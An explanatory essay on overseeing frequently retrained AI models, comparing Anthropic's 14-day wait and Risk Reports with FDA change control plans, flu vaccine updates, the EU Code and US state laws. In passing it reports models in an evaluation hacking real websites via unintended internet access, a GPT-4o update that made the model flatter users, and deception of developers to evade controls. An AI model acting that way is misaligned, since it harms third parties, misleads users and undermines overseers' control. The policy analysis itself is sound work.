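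In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. He wants companies to assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The first formal decision would then come well before a product launch.

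In November 2026, Anthropic announced, as an experiment, that it would wait 14 days before using new frontier models in capabilities research. This is a limited kind of internal staging. It doesn't ban testing or other internal work, so it wouldn't by itself prevent a break-in during a safety test.

Lifland predicts that if a company kept up a 14-day wait for each model throughout a period of rapid AI progress, the full automation of AI research would come a median of about two weeks later. He considers the wait worthwhile, partly as practice for longer ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the wait badly inadequate. He calculates that even if there were six more generations of Claude before Anthropic lost control, the waits would total only 84 days.

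Both judge the wait mainly as a way to slow AI progress. Its value as a safety check on a particular model depends on what evaluators do with the 14 days and whether they can extend the wait if they find a problem. The wait also suits occasional large releases better than continuous ones. A company that retrained its research model every five hours and applied the wait to every version would always be using a version about 67 behind the latest.

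## Approving planned changes in advance and reporting at intervals

Any rule that applies to each version separately, such as a required test or waiting period, gets harder to follow as versions multiply. A regulator can instead approve the process for making new versions, so that changes that follow it need no separate approval. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, already does this for medical AI. A company can also assess all the models it has in use together every few months. Anthropic published its first joint assessment of its models in February 2026.

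### How the FDA approves changes in advance

A manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device normally has to make a new submission to the FDA, often a 510(k). This is awkward for software that the manufacturer could improve by retraining it every month. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without another submission.

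In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers of AI-enabled devices for three documents. One of these, the description of modifications, lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make, such as retraining to reduce false alarms or accepting images from another make of scanner. The FDA wants a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. The manufacturer must also explain whether updates will be automatic and whether every hospital will get the same updates.

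The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will collect data for each change, keep the test data separate from the training data, retrain the model, release the update and inform users. It also specifies the tests that the retrained model must pass. The manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance and does not release an update that misses any of them.

In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the protocol controls the risks. It also has to consider how the changes affect one another and what happens if it makes all of them.

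Suppose a tool finds 90% of strokes on brain scans, and its plan allows a retrained version if the 95% lower bound on that figure stays above 88%. On 1,000 scans of stroke patients, a retrained version that finds 90% has a lower bound of 88.4% and passes, while one that finds 89% has a lower bound of 87.4% and fails. Because the FDA has already approved the rule, the manufacturer can act on either result without showing it to the agency first.

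An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps someone holding an ultrasound probe capture usable pictures of the heart. In one of the studies behind its authorisation, eight nurses with no expertise in ultrasound used it to take standard images, and five cardiologists judged the quality. The FDA authorised the software in February 2020, before the law formally provided for change control plans. The agency's 2021 action plan for AI in medical software noted that the manufacturer had used such a plan to cover future changes.

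A maker generally can't use a plan to change what a device is for. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA described a hypothetical app that helps dermatologists assess skin lesions from phone photographs. The maker could plan to improve the app's accuracy with more images, or to support more phones. Offering the app directly to patients would need a new review, because patients might rely on it in place of a doctor. Significant changes to the plan itself also usually need a new submission.

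The law also limits drift across products. If another manufacturer wants to show that its device is equivalent to one with a plan, it must compare its device with the version the FDA reviewed, as it was before any planned changes. A fixed reference model limits drift for an AI developer in the same way.

There is little evidence on how well these plans work. Only a small minority of the AI devices authorised through 2024 had one, and outsiders usually see a summary at most. Public documents on AI devices in general are also patchy. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) covered 692 devices and found detailed performance results for 46.1% and a prospective study of the device after its release for 9.0%. Most of those devices had no change control plan, so these figures don't show how well the plans work. But if outsiders can't find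 out how well the original device performed, they can't tell whether its planned updates perform worse.

### The yearly flu vaccine

Influenza vaccines are an older example of a product that changes on a schedule. The virus mutates, so the World Health Organization recommends strains for each hemisphere's coming season, and national regulators decide which ones to use. In the United States, manufacturers make the updated vaccine with the process the FDA has already licensed. They need approval for the strain change but don't have to run a new clinical trial.

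Approving the process gives good assurance that each year's vaccine is pure and has the intended strength, but much less assurance that it will prevent flu. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that vaccination cut the risk of medically treated flu by 60% in the 2010–11 season but by only 19% in 2014–15, when many of the circulating viruses had drifted from the vaccine strain. Health agencies therefore measure effectiveness again every season.

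### What general-purpose models lack

| Condition | AI medical device | Flu vaccine | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | One stated use | Preventing flu | Almost anything people ask |
| What an update changes | Items on an approved list | The strains | Potentially any behaviour |
| Same process, similar product? | Usually, and a set test checks it | Yes, from decades of production | Not reliably |
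| Test of success | Comparison with known diagnoses | Laboratory tests of strength and purity | Good tests for some harms only |
| Who can refuse permission | The FDA | The FDA | The developer itself |

The third row is the most serious obstacle. Fraser and colleagues found that chance alone can make one model less safe than another from the same recipe, so approving the recipe would approve both. A plan for a chatbot would also need to require a test of every finished version, but those tests would miss any fault nobody had thought to look for.

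Plans are more promising for narrow AI products. A filter that blocks dangerous requests has one purpose and a limited set of outputs, and it can be tested on examples with known answers. A developer could set its pass marks in advance, retrain it daily, and treat any new kind of input as outside the plan.

A plan could usefully limit how even a general-purpose model is trained. OpenAI's GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users included a new reward. If a plan had listed the rewards OpenAI could use, adding that one would have triggered a fuller review before anyone looked at the test scores. An impact assessment might still have missed the problem, but someone would have had to consider the combined effect of the update's changes.

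### Anthropic's Risk Reports

In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since July 8, 2026, Anthropic takes the other approach and commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months rather than for each release. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the latest dated entry on the company's policy page in mid-November was the August Risk Report, so version 3.4 was apparently still current.

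A Risk Report covers every model that Anthropic has in public use on a chosen date, up to 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models that could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, including any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The company describes the evidence about each model and its safeguards, estimates the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify it. It can analyse similar models together to avoid repetition, but it must justify the grouping.

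The company must also report noteworthy changes in its safeguards since the previous report, including temporary ones, and review its decisions in that period to start using high-risk internal models.

Anthropic publishes a separate analysis of one model in two situations:

- It releases a model that is significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public.
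- It determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any it has analysed. It then has 30 days to publish.

Like a fixed reference model, this baseline catches small gains that add up, as long as Anthropic hasn't publicly analysed the models in between. But an analysis in a system card, the document that accompanies a release, is enough to move the baseline, and that analysis may be much less detailed than a Risk Report.

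System cards can also reuse the reasoning in a risk report. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low and referred readers to the August Risk Report for the reason. This avoids repeating a long argument for each model, but any mistake in the report carries over into later system cards.

The rule would work badly for a product on Cursor's schedule, because the report would only have to cover the version in use on the coverage date. A company that retrains this often should report on every version it has had in service since the previous coverage date, grouped by lineage, and include the results of random audits.

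### What the August report revealed

Anthropic's second Risk Report had a coverage date of July 15, 2026. Axios had reported on it by August 14, so the company used most or all of its 30 days. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the coverage date was before Claude Opus 5 was released.

The report did cover a stronger model, which Anthropic called Model 2 and had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). On a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, the blogger thezvi recounts in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A system that required reports only on public releases would not have covered Model 2.

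Looking back also revealed failures in the company's own safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over about eleven months. Anthropic downgraded its February verdict as a result. Testing a model's weights would not have found this fault, because it was in the system around the model.

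Reporting on a schedule didn't uncover every problem, however. Models in one of Anthropic's evaluations had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. thezvi points out that the company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. After these and other cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

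### How much can change between reports

METR reported in November 2026 that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. After *t* months, the horizon has grown by a factor of

2<sup>*t*/3.6</sup>

Over six months, this comes to a factor of about 3.2. If the best model could do eight-hour tasks when one report came out, the best model six months later could do tasks of about 25 hours. The 30-day allowance widens the gap, because a report can already be a month out of date when it appears.

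| Time between reports | Growth between reports | Growth since the last coverage date, just before the next report |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 3.9-fold |
| 12 months | 10-fold | 12-fold |

A company that used the full allowance would have to report about every 2.6 months to keep the last column to no more than a doubling. That is slightly shorter than the shortest interval Anthropic plans for.

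Models' time horizons were also growing more slowly when Anthropic adopted a six-month interval for its evaluations in October 2024. METR estimated in March 2025 that horizons had been doubling about every seven months, or growing 1.8-fold in six months. At the current pace, the same growth takes about three months.

These figures describe the best models on mostly software tasks, so they don't measure how fast risk is growing. A horizon three times as long could matter enormously for a model close to automating AI research and very little for one that drafts emails. Anthropic's separate analyses should also fill part of the gap. But the calculation suggests nobody should treat a six-month-old conclusion about capability as current, especially if the model was close to a threshold.

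Something like this happened within months of the August report. One threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In August, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. On November 10, 118 days after the coverage date, it announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Zinner's newsletter article lists a bot as co-author but quotes the filings directly.

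Anthropic based the determination on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had judged, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. Both judgements can be right, because a trend across several models can meet the threshold. Testing versions one at a time is a poor way to detect a trend, which is one of the better arguments for assessing a company's models together. Yet the policy requires separate analyses only for individual models, and the company could wait until the next scheduled report to cover a change in its overall pace.

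In a November 2 filing, Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it had happened. Benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced the models, so even monthly reports would lag somewhat.

### The European Union's six-monthly updates

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has a similar interval. Under Measure 7.6, a company must send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for each model that is among its most capable on the market. It doesn't have to if:

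- the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed since the last report;
- the company will release a more capable model within a month; or
- the model is similarly safe or safer, compared with a reference model, for every risk identified.

The exception for an upcoming release is sensible if the new model gets its own full report. But a company that released models as often as Anthropic did in the second half of 2026, by 新智元's count, would nearly always be within a month of its next release, so it could often skip an update if the next model were more capable. The exception for unchanged models is hard to use honestly without testing, because a company can't know that a retrained model's propensities are the same until it measures them.

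| | Anthropic's Risk Reports | The Code's six-monthly updates |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | All public models and some internal ones | Each of the most capable models on the market |
| Interval | Three to six months | At most six months, with exceptions |
| Reader | The public, with redactions | The AI Office |
| Early update | A significantly more capable or riskier model | Evidence that the safety argument no longer holds |
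| Nature of the duty | A company policy, which the company can change | A commitment under a voluntary code linked to the AI Act |

The Code's early update is the stronger of the two, because Anthropic's depends on having a notable new model.

### Who decides what counts as significant

Anthropic decides whether a model is significantly more capable, which models are similar enough to group together, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors being just as risky.

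Critics object to how much this leaves open. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls flexibility the policy's basic design principle and argues that the February rewrite broke promises that people had based important decisions on. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the changes, recalled Anthropic employees saying that the policy was an explicit commitment and that outsiders should hold the company to it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, calls the reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

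Companies can also change how they define their thresholds. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. It revised the threshold for automated research in April and July, and the one for novel biological and chemical weapons in May. thezvi expects companies to rewrite a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless, and thinks they should need much stronger reasons to rewrite one that a model is about to cross. Companies could apply both the old and new definitions in the first report after a change, so that readers could see whether the new wording changed the conclusion.

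Anthropic wants discretion because it found that tests specified in advance could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It also found lists of required safeguards too rigid for future models. Reporting on a longer cycle than system cards is supposed to allow more thorough work, and the 30-day allowance spares staff from adding last-minute changes. The company stopped promising certain safeguards unconditionally because, it argues, the least careful developers would set the pace if it paused alone.

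The arguments about testing are convincing for short-lived models, since any fixed list of tests would soon be out of date. But it's unclear from them why Anthropic can't put a number on "significantly more capable", as its old fourfold rule did, even a rough one that it expects to revise. On the broader question, GovAI partly agrees with Anthropic and thinks it's better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments the company won't follow.

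### What outside reviewers have added

Under version 3.4, Anthropic must get a full external review only if a report covers a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and the report is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusions. The Trust can also request a review, but thezvi notes that it didn't for the August report.

METR reviewed parts of that report anyway. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

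METR separately reviewed the section on AI research and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. Using figures from the private version, it calculated a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of two, and considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by July 15. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. Readers of the public version couldn't have calculated the factor themselves, which is a good argument for outside review. But METR published its review on November 5, 113 days after the coverage date, and time horizons double in about that time.

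Reviewers who already work inside a company could respond faster. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to get access similar to an employee's and would publish its own risk assessments. The company said it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant, because some of it could help malicious people or competitors. Embedding reviewers should also make short testing windows less of a problem, since evaluators who follow a model throughout its development don't have to start from nothing each time.

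Outsiders can also assess several companies at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could operate outside their developers' control. It covered the same fixed period for all four companies, February 16 to March 16, which makes them easier to compare and prevents each from choosing a convenient date, although this was a pilot and the companies took part voluntarily.

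### What state laws require

Three American states require some of these checks, or soon will. Their laws attach duties to different things, which matters when versions are replaced quickly.

| Duty | Attaches to | When |
|---|---|---|
| California: transparency report | A model | On release of a new or substantially modified frontier model |
| California: summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | A developer | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
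| California: report of a critical safety incident | An incident | Within 15 days |
| New York: published safety framework | A developer | From January 1, 2027 |
| New York: report of a critical safety incident | An incident | Within 72 hours, from January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois: independent audit | A developer | Every year from 2028 |

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers, but not smaller ones, to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries are the closest thing in American law to Anthropic's Risk Reports, and could cover a powerful model that is never released to the public.

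New York's RAISE Act applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' November 2026 article *New York RAISE Act*. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

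An annual audit is too infrequent to cover each model, and at METR's rate the best models' time horizons would grow tenfold between audits. Auditors can still check whether the company followed its own procedures, kept its records and investigated its incidents. Anthropic has promised a similar third-party review about once a year, but only of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. A good result would show that the company did what it had promised, but its procedures could still be inadequate.

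Duties triggered by incidents suit short-lived models better, because retiring a version doesn't cancel them. California's definition of an incident covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and indicates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But someone has to notice the incident and identify the version responsible. At Cursor's fastest pace, a product would go through about 14 more versions before New York's reporting deadline and 72 before California's. A developer that had kept neither the weights nor the logs would have little to report.

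All three laws target companies that develop frontier models. A firm that fine-tunes an open model for its own business will usually fall outside them, however often it retrains the model.
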